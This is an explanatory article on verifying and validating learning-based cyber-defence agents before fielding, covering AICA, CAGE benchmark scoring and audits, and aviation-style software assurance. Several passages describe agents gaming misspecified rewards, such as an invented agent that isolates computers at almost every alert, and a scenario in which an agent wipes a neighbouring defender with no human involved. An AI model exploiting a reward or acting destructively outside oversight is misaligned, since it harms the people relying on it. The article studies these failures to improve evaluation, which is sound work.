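# Verifying and validating learning-based autonomous agents before they are fielded

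## What learning-based agents are, and what verification and validation mean

A learning-based autonomous agent is software, or a machine controlled by software, that observes its surroundings, chooses its own actions towards a goal, and has learned how to choose them from data or experience. Examples include driverless cars, some drones and robots, and some programs that defend computer networks. Before putting a system into service, engineers verify and validate it. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that both the system and the specification serve their intended purpose. Both practices were developed for software whose behaviour programmers wrote line by line, and it is an open question how well they carry over to learned behaviour.

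### An agent that isolates and restores computers

Take a military vehicle with three computers on one internal network. One runs the radio, one the navigation, and one the battle management system, which carries orders and position reports. Malware may have got in during maintenance. A software agent on the network receives alerts from an intrusion detector and the results of file checks. At each step it can do nothing, isolate a computer by cutting its connections, or restore a computer from a clean backup.

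This is a cut-down version of the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA). *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2019) outlines AICA's design for the NATO research group IST-152. Most security tools watch traffic, raise alerts and leave recovery to people. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes AICA as "a doer, not merely a watcher". The case for letting software act alone is that an enemy may jam the vehicle's communications, the crew will rarely have the skill or time to fight malware, and some attacks call for a response within seconds.

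The agent repeatedly observes, chooses an action, and carries it out. A learning agent also uses the record of what it did and what followed to change the knowledge it draws on for its next choice. Kott and colleagues write part of that record as an episode, $E_j = (\{a_i, e_i\}, V_j)$, where the $a_i$ are actions, the $e_i$ are the resulting observations, and $V_j$ is a number that rates the situation at the end. In one of their examples, the agent checks the file system, finds an unexpected file, deletes it, and confirms that it is gone. The agent then observes enemy command traffic anyway, and the episode gets a value of −0.09.

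Deleting the file removed a symptom, but the attacker was still there. The true condition of the network is its *state*. With three computers, each either clean or under the attacker's control, there are $2^3 = 8$ possible states. The agent never sees the state directly. It sees alerts, which can be false, and a lack of alerts can also be misleading. This is called *partial observability*. Such problems are usually modeled mathematically as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the probability that each action turns one state into another, the probability that each state produces a given observation, and a *reward*, which is a number that scores each step. A *policy* is the rule, often a trained neural network, that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action. Training adjusts the policy to increase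 the expected total reward.

Some invented numbers show how these pieces fit together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker controls the radio computer, and that the detector raises an alert on 80% of compromised computers and on 10% of clean ones. An alert comes in. The chance that the attacker controls the computer is now

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.10} \approx 0.47,$$

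so the alert is slightly more likely to be false than true. Say that a compromised computer costs 5 points if the agent leaves it running, and that isolating it costs 1 point and stops the damage. Leaving it alone then costs about 2.4 points on average, and the better choice is to isolate. Now put the vehicle in combat, where losing the radio costs 10 points. The evidence is the same and the better choice is to leave the radio on. What changed is a number that some person had to pick.

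An agent can do harm both by acting wrongly and by failing to act. Kott and colleagues say that it may break a friendly computer, disable important software, or corrupt or delete data, and that nobody can guarantee otherwise. A false alarm can lead it to cut off a message that the mission depends on. A missed attack leaves the malware free to work, and in a military setting Kott and colleagues weigh the agent's mistakes against the death or destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

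One of their scenarios, with invented timings, shows how quickly such errors could compound. An agent detects a probable intruder and asks its command node for instructions, then asks two neighbouring agents. Ten seconds into the scenario, it has received no reply. It isolates the suspected malware in a decoy environment because it is not confident in its detection. At 23 seconds, a late reply from one neighbour arrives with an invalid signature. The agent infers that the attacker has taken over that neighbour, quarantines it, and overwrites it with a copy of itself. The inference is correct in this scenario, but if a harmless fault had caused the bad signature, the agent would have wiped a working defender during an attack, with no human involved at any point.

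### Two questions about a product

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm gave the standard short statement of the difference between verification and validation. As quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, the question in verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question in validation is "am I building the right product?" Easterbrook (2010), in *the difference between verification and validation*, reproduces an explanation he drafted in the 1990s for the NASA facility that does this work independently of a project's developers. He writes that verification helps show whether software is of high quality but cannot ensure that the system is useful.

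The University of Strathclyde's course text *CS208 Logic & Algorithms* defines validation as comparing the specification with the outside world, and verification as comparing the finished system with the specification. For the vehicle, a specification might require the agent to respond to an alert within two seconds and never to isolate two computers at once. Verification can establish whether the agent meets these requirements. Validation is still needed to judge whether a crew is safer with such an agent on board, because an agent could meet both requirements and still isolate the wrong computer every time.

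Reward functions are a good place to see the gap. The AICA volume includes a deliberately simple demonstration agent that manages honeypots, which are decoy servers meant to draw attackers away from real ones. Its reward is

$$R = a\,\frac{\text{attacks on honeypots}}{\text{attacks on real servers}} + b\,\frac{\text{resources freed or used}}{\text{total resources}} + c\,\frac{\text{justified calls for help}}{\text{false calls for help}},$$

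with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ that the designers tune before or during early training. Verification can confirm that the code computes this formula. But the first term also rises when the honeypots attract additional attacks and the real servers suffer exactly as many as before, so an agent could raise its score without making anyone safer. Only validation would catch that. The last term has a cruder fault: it has no value at all for an agent that never raises a false alarm, and a careful reader can find that without running anything.

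So the specification needs checking as well as the agent. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, note that some authors find Boehm's two questions insufficient for this reason. They separate *needs*, the outcomes people want, from *requirements*, the functions a system must perform. System verification compares the system with its requirements, and system validation compares it with the needs. Validating the requirements is a separate task, which involves checking whether a system that fulfilled them would satisfy the needs.

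Their theory starts from the idea that verification and validation both build knowledge. Verification uses information about a system, while validation uses information about how the system operates together with other systems. An engineer can learn a good deal about whether the network agent meets its specification by examining the agent alone, but validating it also requires a network, a crew and an attacker, or believable substitutes for them.

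### The three questions that the NATO group left open

IST-152 brought together scientists from 11 countries between 2016 and 2019, as Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, recount. Near the end of the reference architecture stands a table of research challenges, with a row for each component of the agent and further rows for matters such as development and maintenance. The row for verification and validation has three entries. In paraphrase:

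- Can simulation validate the design of agents, together with the confidence estimators that go with it?
- Do verification and validation apply to what an agent knows?
- How can anyone measure and validate the efficiency, or "pertinence", of what agents and swarms achieve before declaring them fit for service?

(The entry on simulation is worded as a topic in the original. The other two are questions there as well.)

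A *confidence estimator* is a component that estimates how likely a prediction is to be right, or an action or whole task is to succeed. In AICA, these estimators accompany predictions about how the world changes, such as the prediction that restoring the radio computer from backup will return it to normal. An agent's *knowledge* is whatever it uses to interpret and predict its world and to choose actions, including rules, stored cases, models or network weights. A *swarm* is a group of agents that act together, with or without a leader.

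Kott and colleagues pose the three questions without answering them, and the table does not define "pertinence". The term can be read as how closely an agent's actions and their results fit the mission it was given, taking into account any harm or burden to others. On that reading, an agent that removes the malware by shutting down every computer in the vehicle is effective but not pertinent.

Appendices to the same volume sketch partial approaches. One lists three ways to contain the errors of learning agents: understand machine learning well enough to prove limits on an agent's behaviour, run enough tests to give informal guarantees, or deploy several agents and let them vote. These are hopes for future research more than methods. Another appendix, on the honeypot agent, is more concrete. It proposes a test network in which the testers generate all the legitimate traffic. Any other traffic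 must then come from an attacker, which makes it easy to sort justified calls for help from false ones. The approach is sound for that narrow measure, but it shows much less about whether the agent would cope with a real network, where nobody has labelled the traffic in advance.

Théron and Kott listed certification and simulation at the scale of real networks among twelve main challenges. In 2019, they estimated that daily military use was at least 10 to 15 years away.

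### Why learned behaviour is hard to check

A tester can, at least in principle, trace the behaviour of conventional software back to a written requirement, but not that of a trained policy. The policy's designers specified a reward and a training procedure, and the decision to isolate the radio at 47% and leave it alone at 10% came from the training. AICA does have written requirements, for example that the agent must observe its rules of engagement when it takes destructive actions, but no tester could derive from them what the agent should do about a particular alert. Complete written specifications are very rare for ordinary software too, as the University of Strathclyde text points out, but a programmer who fills a gap in one makes a choice that a colleague can read and question.

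Kott and colleagues describe an agent that asks its command node for instructions but often gets no answer in a jammed environment. They remark that it would be undesirable for the agent to learn that such requests are generally fruitless and stop making them, though stopping could be sensible from the standpoint of reward. A rule against this is easy to write once someone has thought of it, but the agent may also learn undesirable lessons that nobody has anticipated.

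A tester also cannot list everything the agent might meet. The three-computer network has 8 states, but a network of 100 computers has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, even if we track only whether the attacker controls each computer. Partial observability adds to the problem because the policy responds to a history of observations. If each of the three computers either raises an alert or stays silent at every step, ten steps produce $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible alert histories. Real agents could have thousands of possible actions and observations. Kott and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that anyone could build a sufficiently complete model of how a computer network responds to actions. They are more hopeful about normal operation, since most army systems have precisely defined operating parameters and a baseline of ordinary behaviour should be attainable. Attacks have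 no such baseline, and attackers will look for cases the testers left out.

Finally, the agent changes when it learns. A test result describes the policy the agent had during the test, and an agent that has since updated its policy may behave differently even in the cases it passed. Kott and colleagues call for new ways to certify and validate such an agent because it leaves training with knowledge it did not have when it entered. The agent can also change during the test. The proposed trial of the honeypot agent would be long, to give the agent time to learn from each attack. The agent would therefore be different by the end of the trial, and it is unclear which version the score would describe. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the policy before the test and keeping it frozen in service, but the agent then cannot adapt when the malware changes.

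Anyone who has to pass or fail such an agent must first define a good outcome, because every later test scores the agent against that definition. They then check the agent itself, with methods that range from ordinary software testing through mathematical proof to an examination of its knowledge. The work in simulation follows, and it addresses four questions: whether the simulator is good enough, how often the agent fails in it, how far to trust the agent's confidence, and how a whole swarm performs. The last step is to decide whether to field the agent, and this decision must be made again whenever the agent learns.

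## Deciding what a good outcome is and measuring it

Evaluators have to define a good outcome in writing before the first test, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a measure on which their preferred agent scores best.

### From the mission to a list of measures

Suppose the vehicle from the running example is going on patrol. The crew must be able to receive orders, send position reports and call for help. An evaluator can turn this into *outcome measures*, which are numbers computed from what happened in the world or the simulator, and never from what the agent reports about itself:

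- Mission success: the share of patrols on which every service worked when the crew needed it.
- Harm from the agent's own actions: the clean computers it isolated or wiped, and the good data it destroyed.
- Cost to legitimate users: the minutes the crew spent without a service, whether the attacker or the agent took it away.
- Time to recover: the minutes from a compromise until the computer is both clean and working. An isolated computer has not recovered.
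- Unacceptable events: for example, cutting the radio while the crew is under fire.

Unacceptable events need a limit of their own. If the evaluator folds them into an average, enough quiet patrols will pay for a disaster.

The measures of harm and burden on users guard against an agent that defeats malware by shutting everything down. A report by the Alan Turing Institute and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also warns of this shortcut. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) presents a simulator that reports service uptime, the number of isolated computers and the time to containment alongside the reward. These figures show when an agent prevents compromise by "destroying network utility".

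Someone also has to decide how much each computer matters. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), an outside party that had designed the network's functions rated each type of computer from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The penalty for shutting down a computer's application was the full availability rating, and the penalty for only restricting the computer's network connections was half that. Using an outsider is a sensible precaution, since developers may unintentionally choose weights that favor their agent.

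*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) calls for measures that let defenders set such priorities and that follow an attack over time. Following the attack matters because two patrols can both end with a clean network even though one crew was without its orders for two minutes and the other for forty. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) gives confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and integrity and availability 0.2 each, and treats these weights as dependent on the application. They might suit an office that holds many personal records, but a crew that may have to call for help would want availability to count for more.

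### Efficiency and pertinence

Kott and colleagues write of "efficiency/pertinence". It helps to separate the two ideas, though doing so is an interpretation of the NATO group's wording. *Efficiency* is the result obtained relative to what it required, such as time, computing power or restoring computers. *Pertinence* is how well the results fit the mission. An agent that isolates the wrong computer in half a second with a single command acts quickly and uses few resources, but it has done the wrong thing.

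Efficiency is easier to measure. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a review of security agents built on language models, cites 25 papers that report time-based measures such as response time. The review also warns that two agents with the same success rate can differ in efficiency and risk. A shorter sequence of actions may save money and expose less to attack, or it may mean that the agent examined very little.

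*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* tries to measure something closer to pertinence. Its alignment score is the share of steps on which the agent picks an action from a set that serves a chosen priority, such as availability. The score helps identify an agent that tends to choose actions outside that set, but an agent could pick an approved action at every step and still lose the radio. That is a reason to report the score alongside measures of damage, as the study does.

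### Why the training reward is a poor acceptance measure

Researchers often compare cyber-defence agents on the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE), a series of public challenges in which agents defend a simulated network against scripted attackers. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe the second challenge, whose network supports a factory. At each step the defender receives

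$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - s - r - 10\,d,$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the numbers of ordinary computers and servers that the attacker fully controls, $r$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts the main operational server. (The attacker starts with one computer that the defender cannot clean, hence $h-1$.)

Under the formula, one step of disruption is as bad as ten restorations, or as letting the attacker hold an ordinary computer for 100 steps. A factory manager might reject both ratios, but training can work without anyone consulting a manager.

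Such reward values determine what the agent does. In the ransomware scenario of *NetForge RL*, a defender earns 5 points for isolating a compromised computer and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. If we ignore later effects and any penalties for acting, isolating a computer has a positive expected reward when $5p > 2(1-p)$, that is, when the probability $p$ that it is compromised exceeds about 29%. An agent trained on these values would cut off the vehicle's radio after the 47% alert in the running example, whether or not the vehicle was in combat.

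Training pushes the agent towards anything that raises the reward, including behaviour the designers forgot to penalise, so the reward is the measure most likely to overstate the agent's performance. A measure that was not used in training is not subject to this effect.

The reward can also miss events. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, noticed that an attacker can take over a computer and the defender can clean it within a single simulated step. The simulator computes the reward afterwards, so the reward misses the compromise. They replace the reward with a ground-truth score, which is the larger of the number of machines compromised during the step and the number compromised at its end. Computing this score requires the network's true state, which no live defender can see, so it can only be used in tests.

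One comparison of agents trained on different rewards used 25 training runs for each reward and 1,000 evaluation episodes for each final policy. On the second CAGE network, agents trained with a simple reward for steps with no new compromise had an average of 1.29 compromised machines, against 1.41 for agents trained with the standard reward. In the worst 5% of evaluations, the agents trained with the simple reward did worse, with 3.11 compromised machines against 2.02.

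The two kinds of agent also differed in what they let the attacker do. Under the simple reward, the attacker gained full control of machines in the middle, enterprise part of the network 1.31 times per episode, compared with 21.80 times under the standard reward. But it disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03. Bates and colleagues call this increase slight and judge the simple reward's agents much better aligned with security goals. That is reasonable if intrusion is the main worry. If the factory stops whenever the server does, the ninefold increase in disruptions would matter more, and the standard agents are the better choice. Choosing between them therefore requires a statement of the mission as well as these data.

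### Doing nothing, a simple rule and a skilled person

A score means little without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of language-model agents that handle customer requests. Some tasks call for a refusal, such as when a customer requests a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends in the right state, so doing nothing can be scored as a correct refusal.

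An evaluator can also make the attacker do nothing. Kiely and colleagues included an inactive attacker to expose defenders that act when there is no threat, and almost all the entries got a perfect score of zero. But when there is no attack, the formula penalizes only restorations, so a perfect score shows only that the agent restored no machines. It may still have interfered with users in ways the formula doesn't penalize.

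Comparing a learned component with simple rules shows whether learning improved the result. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Highnam and colleagues, 2022) describes the winner of the first CAGE challenge, which has one specialist policy for each of two attackers and a learned controller that chooses between them. It averaged −8.43. Choosing a specialist at random gave −37.6, and choosing with perfect knowledge of the attacker gave −8.41. The controller therefore had almost nothing left to gain, and any further improvement would have to come from the specialists, which were brittle. One scored −10.80 against the attacker it trained on and −61.05 against the other.

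Comparing the agent with a skilled person is more expensive. Kott and colleagues proposed ending the first phase of AICA's development with experiments that compare the agent's repair plans with those of experienced human defenders. The cyber-range study also included a comparison with people, discussed again under simulators. For the vehicle, the human result is mainly a benchmark. An expert will rarely be on board, so the realistic alternatives to the agent are a fixed rule or nothing.

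### What an audit of CAGE Challenge 4 found

In the fourth CAGE challenge, five agents defend as a team in episodes of 500 steps. The reward consists of penalties for work that simulated users lose, services they cannot reach, and damage that the attacker completes, so a score nearer zero is better. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, November 2026) audits this benchmark.

Rice and colleagues began by reproducing two published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Other researchers use both as baselines because their code and trained weights are public. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition, but none of the four teams above it released anything to run. They held the software versions constant and ran each defender with four sets of random seeds, 100 episodes per set. Each defender's published score fell inside the resulting interval.

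| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
| Reproduced score (95% interval) | −191.34 (−202.61 to −180.07) | −131.34 (−140.61 to −122.08) |
| Score on 100 shared scenarios | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Restore commands per episode | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Share of loss from the Restore charge | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| Score with the "busy" check switched off | −286.90 | −282.41 |

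The last three rows concern a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables omit. The simulator deducts one point from the team for each Restore command. Actions take time, five steps for a Restore, and the simulator discards any command sent to an agent that is still busy, without an error message. It still deducts the point for a discarded Restore.

KEEP and H-MARL both avoid this by checking whether an agent is busy, using a flag that is not in the challenge's documented observations. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, the team sent 145.98 extra Restores per episode to busy agents, and its score fell by 145.98 points. The simulator carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes with or without the check, so the recorded loss more than doubled even though nothing different happened to the network.

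The 41.4% figure for KEEP has a different cause, since nearly all of KEEP's Restores ran. Wiping a machine interrupts its users, so some penalty is reasonable, but it means that about two-fifths of the score does not measure damage by the attacker. By the simulator's true state, only 45.6% of KEEP's Restores hit a machine that the attacker held just before the wipe finished. If a Restore counts as correct whenever an earlier alert had flagged the machine, the figure rises to 71.6%. An evaluator who wants to know how often the agent wipes clean machines needs the lower figure.

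The discarded commands also misled the auditors when they studied a scripted supervisor that overrides the defenders. Against a more damaging attacker, the supervisor seemed to recover 48.7% of the added loss for KEEP but only 14.0% for H-MARL, so the auditors concluded that H-MARL was harder to direct. But H-MARL's agents had been busy more often, so more of their commands were discarded. Once the supervisor waited for agents to be free, it recovered 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL, with overlapping intervals.

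### Ranking two agents when the scores are noisy

KEEP's network gives each possible action a probability and then draws one at random, so the same policy can play the same scenario differently each time. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the scenarios, but not those that the policy uses. Rice and colleagues replayed the same 100 scenarios with four different draws. The standard deviation was 59.39 points between draws on the same scenario and 21.03 points between scenarios. The policy's own sampling therefore accounts for

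$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 88.9\%$$

of the variance in an episode's score (the 95% interval is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%). The average of two runs of the *same* policy on the same 100 scenarios differed by as much as 14.9 points. On the competition's leaderboard, first and second place are 4.65 points apart.

An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{59.39^2 + 21.03^2}/\sqrt{100} \approx 6.3$ points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of $6.3\sqrt{2} \approx 8.9$ points. The leaderboard does not report how noisy the leading entries are, but if they are as noisy as KEEP, two equally good agents would finish at least 4.65 points apart in about 60% of competitions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size at the 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 2,900 episodes for each agent.

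Using the same scenarios for both agents reduces the standard error of the difference only from 8.9 to about 8.4, because scenarios contribute little of the variance.

KEEP and H-MARL are much further apart, at 50.89 points on the shared scenarios. That is nearly six standard errors, so the difference in score is real. But 40.3 of those points come from the difference in their Restore penalties. Whether H-MARL is the better defender therefore depends largely on whether one point accurately reflects how much restoring a machine harms the mission. That harm may be close to zero on a vehicle with a spare radio but enormous in combat without one. Running more episodes would make the score more precise but would not help determine whether the penalty is right.

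A ranking can also depend on the attacker. In the second CAGE challenge, the entry that did best against one attacker over 100 steps did clearly worse than another entry against the second attacker. The organisers ran 1,000 episodes per condition and published confidence intervals. In the fourth challenge, KEEP's loss rises from 187.32 to 1,115.65 when the attacker concentrates on doing damage.

The policy's randomness matters in the field as well as in testing, because a fielded agent would also sample its actions and the crew would get only one draw. The standard deviation of KEEP's score between draws was 36.5 points in the median scenario and 335.4 in the most variable one. Making KEEP always take its most probable action removes this source of variation but lowers the average score to −552.22.

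Someone choosing between training methods also has to account for variation between training runs. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training code, then retrained it from scratch with three different seeds, and the results ranged from −316.72 to −189.97. Repeated evaluation of one frozen policy is enough to judge that policy, but it gives little indication of what the same method would produce if run again.

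The audit ends with a checklist of what anyone who publishes a score should disclose:

- The exact agent: a digital fingerprint of its trained weights, the version of the code, and whether the weights are the released ones or a retraining.
- The sampling: how the policy chose its actions, the seeds for both environment and policy, the number of episodes, and what any reported spread is a spread over.
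- The criterion and scenario: what the evaluators scored, by what rule and on which scenario. If they report how often actions were correct, they must also say what they took as the truth.
- The attacker.
- The counting: whether action counts refer to commands sent or commands carried out and where the counts come from, how many Restores there were of each kind, and whether all the agents' actions went through the part of the simulator that charges for them.

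Rice and colleagues examined five published tables that compare agents on this benchmark, and none included all of the first four checklist items. Their experiments cover one simulator and two learned defenders, so the specific faults may not exist elsewhere. Covering the checklist would take any author about a paragraph.

### A scorecard for the vehicle

The following numbers are invented. Two learned agents, A and B, each defend the vehicle on 1,000 simulated 100-minute patrols, with one step per minute. Their designers borrowed the reward from the second CAGE challenge, counting the radio and navigation computers as ordinary machines and the battle management system as the operational server. The attacker has no permanent foothold, so the formula uses $h$ in place of $h-1$.

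On an average patrol under A, the attacker controls an ordinary machine for 10 machine-minutes and the server for 1 minute, A restores one machine, and the attacker causes 0.1 disruptions. Under B the figures are 20, 2, 4 and 0.1. The average rewards are

$$R_A = -1 - 1 - 1 - 1 = -4, \qquad R_B = -2 - 2 - 4 - 1 = -9.$$

A is clearly better when judged by reward. The evaluator had also fixed five outcome measures in advance, including a limit of zero on cutting the radio in combat, and had collected results for three comparisons. One was a simple rule that restores a machine after two alerts in a row but never touches the radio in combat. Another was a skilled person, who had time for only 40 patrols.

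| | Agent A | Agent B | Do nothing | Simple rule | Skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −4 | −9 | −56 | −12 | −11 |
| Mission success | 88% | 96% | 60% | 94% | 95% |
| Clean machines isolated or wiped, per patrol | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Minutes without radio, per patrol | 14 | 5 | 25 | 7 | 6 |
| Median minutes to recover | 12 | 6 | never | 8 | 15 |
| Patrols with radio cut in combat by the defender | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

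Agent A has learned to isolate a computer at almost every alert. Isolation takes the machine away from the attacker, which raises the reward, and the borrowed formula includes no penalty for it. The crew is left with 14 minutes of radio silence per patrol. A is efficient by the formula's standards because it needs only one restoration per patrol, but this is not the result the crew wanted. A fails the 21 patrols where it cut the radio in combat, and even if those cuts did not count as automatic failures, it would complete fewer missions than the simple rule.

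The designers should probably add a penalty for isolation to the reward and retrain A. They know to do this because someone measured the lost radio time separately, and they will need to check the new reward the same way.

Agent B meets the limit on violations. It had none in 1,000 patrols, but it could still commit one on rare occasions, which the later work on failure rates must address. Its mission success rate is eight points higher than A's, a difference of more than six standard errors, so the evaluator has a strong case for rejecting A. The case for preferring B to the simple rule is much weaker, because B leads by only two points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 3.9, and any engineer could read the rule.

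## Which checks for conventional software still work

An engineer can read the scorecard's simple rule, trace each part to a requirement and test every branch. Agent B scores two points higher than that rule on mission success, but several of those checks do not work on its trained policy or reveal much less about it. The policy is only one part of the agent, and the rest is ordinary software.

### The code around the policy

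A parser reads the detector's messages, other code converts them into the policy's numerical inputs, a filter blocks forbidden actions, and another module sends commands to the computers. Programmers wrote all of this code, so every conventional check applies to it in full.

Faults in an agent's conventional code can do as much harm as a bad policy. If agent B's parser confused the radio with the navigation computer, even a perfectly trained policy would isolate the wrong machine every time. A unit test with one handwritten alert would catch this fault in milliseconds, but because many simulators pass observations directly to the policy and bypass the parser, a thousand simulated patrols might miss it.

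This is a good reason to move hard rules out of the policy. A line of code in the filter makes it impossible for the agent to cut the radio in combat, provided the filter has correct information about whether the vehicle is in combat, while a penalty in the reward only makes it rare. The filter cannot determine whether an alert is real, so that decision stays with the policy.

### Tracing requirements to code

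For ordinary code, engineers must be able to trace every requirement to code that implements it, which exposes missing functions, and every piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes functions nobody asked for. DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software, depends on this tracing. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write that the standard assumes engineers can specify behaviour explicitly, trace it, and verify it through deterministic tests.

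Engineers can trace the rule about the radio to one line in the filter, but not to any particular part of the policy. If the network has 50,000 weights, all of them may contribute to each choice, and nobody can point to the ones that implement "restore a computer only when it is probably compromised". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts this limit in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, writing that requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour as they do in conventional development (EASA, 2026).

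Engineers can still link a requirement to the policy as a whole, and to the data and test results that support it. These links show whether anyone tested the requirement, but they don't reveal functions nobody asked for, so engineers largely lose the ability to trace backward from the policy to its requirements.

Training also adds requirements, such as a minimum number of examples for a rare attack or an acceptable error rate on noisy alerts. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA uses the term *derived requirements* for those that do not trace to a higher one, and tells developers to validate them and pass them to whoever assesses the safety of the whole system. This is sensible because a machine-learning engineer who accepts a 5% error rate may not know how an error would affect the crew.

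### Review, unit tests and regression tests

A reviewer of ordinary code reads the logic and asks whether it is right. Reading 50,000 weights gives no such answer. The reviewer can still read what produced them: the reward function, the training code and the choice of scenarios. Such a review would catch the undefined term in the honeypot agent's reward. (Some agents also hold explicit rules, and a later section takes up how to check those.)

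Unit tests also lose strength, because a network is not guaranteed to treat similar cases alike. Code written to "restore after two alerts in a row" treats all pairs of consecutive alerts the same way, so one test can stand for thousands of cases. A network, by contrast, may restore the radio when the detector's score is 0.80 and do nothing at 0.81. A passed test therefore establishes little beyond the exact history of observations it used, and writing the test requires somebody to know the right action for that history. Unit tests remain useful for properties that hold whatever the right action is, for example that the policy always returns a legal command within two seconds.

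Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. For ordinary code, engineers rerun the old tests, and a new failure usually points to the lines they changed. Retraining can change every weight, so any behaviour can get worse, even when the reason for retraining is narrow.

Suppose agent B succeeds on 960 of 1,000 patrols, and a retrained version succeeds on 970, fixing 30 failures and introducing 20. The 20 new failures don't show up in the average success rate, but a strict rule against new failures would probably block every retraining. The new failures might also be due to chance. If every patrol were equally hard and agent B sampled its actions, two runs of the *same* policy would give about $1000 \times 0.96 \times 0.04 \approx 38$ patrols that passed the first time and failed the second. The evaluator therefore has to run each patrol several times with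 both versions and compare success rates patrol by patrol. The evaluator also has to keep a short list of cases, such as the radio in combat, on which a single failure is enough to reject the new version.

### Structural coverage

*Structural coverage* measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Gaps in coverage show which code no test has reached, and sometimes expose code that no requirement calls for. DO-178C sets the required coverage by assurance level, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level C requires tests to execute every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

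For example, a programmer might type "or" by mistake in a line of the filter that should isolate the radio if the policy requests it *and* the vehicle is out of combat.

| Policy requests isolation | Vehicle out of combat | Result with "and" | Result with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | isolate | isolate |
| no | no | leave on | leave on |
| no | yes | leave on | isolate |
| yes | no | leave on | isolate |

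The top two rows satisfy level B because they produce both outcomes of the decision, but they don't reveal the mistake. MC/DC needs three tests: yes/yes, no/yes and yes/no. The first two differ only in the request, and the first and last differ only in the combat condition, so the tests show that each condition affects the result. Either of the last two tests exposes the "or". For a decision with $n$ independent conditions, MC/DC usually takes about $n+1$ tests, while testing every combination would take $2^n$.

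A neural network has hardly any decisions of this kind. Each layer computes something like

$$y = \max(0,\, Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the input and training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$. The code is a loop of multiplications and additions, and it runs from start to finish on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage.

Structural coverage is still worth measuring for the code that runs a neural network, where it can reveal an untested error handler, but it does not measure the weights, which determine the agent's behaviour. Two agents could run identical code and differ only in their weights. One test of each would give both full coverage, even if one agent cut the radio in combat and the other never did.

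### Counting active neurons

Researchers tried to adapt line coverage to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2017) defined *neuron coverage* as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Their tool altered inputs both to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement meant that at least one network was wrong, so they did not have to label each new input. They found thousands of errors, including cases in which a driving network would have steered into a guard rail.

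Those results showed that the tool found faults, but not that neuron coverage was the reason. Harel-Canada, Wang, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) tested that link in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took existing algorithms that search for inputs a network gets wrong and added a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a more lopsided spread of predictions. They studied classifiers, but the measure seems unlikely to do better on an agent's policy. Coverage is useful for ordinary code because a test cannot find a fault on a line it never runs. A network's behaviour depends on many neurons in combination, so tests can activate every neuron at least once without triggering the faulty behaviour.

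Other researchers proposed finer measures, such as ones that divide each neuron's output range into bands. Aviation regulators instead ask how well the data cover the operating domain. EASA's concept paper suggests dividing the domain into cells, one for each combination of conditions, and counting the data points in each. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also wants applicants to demonstrate, among other things, that their data are complete.

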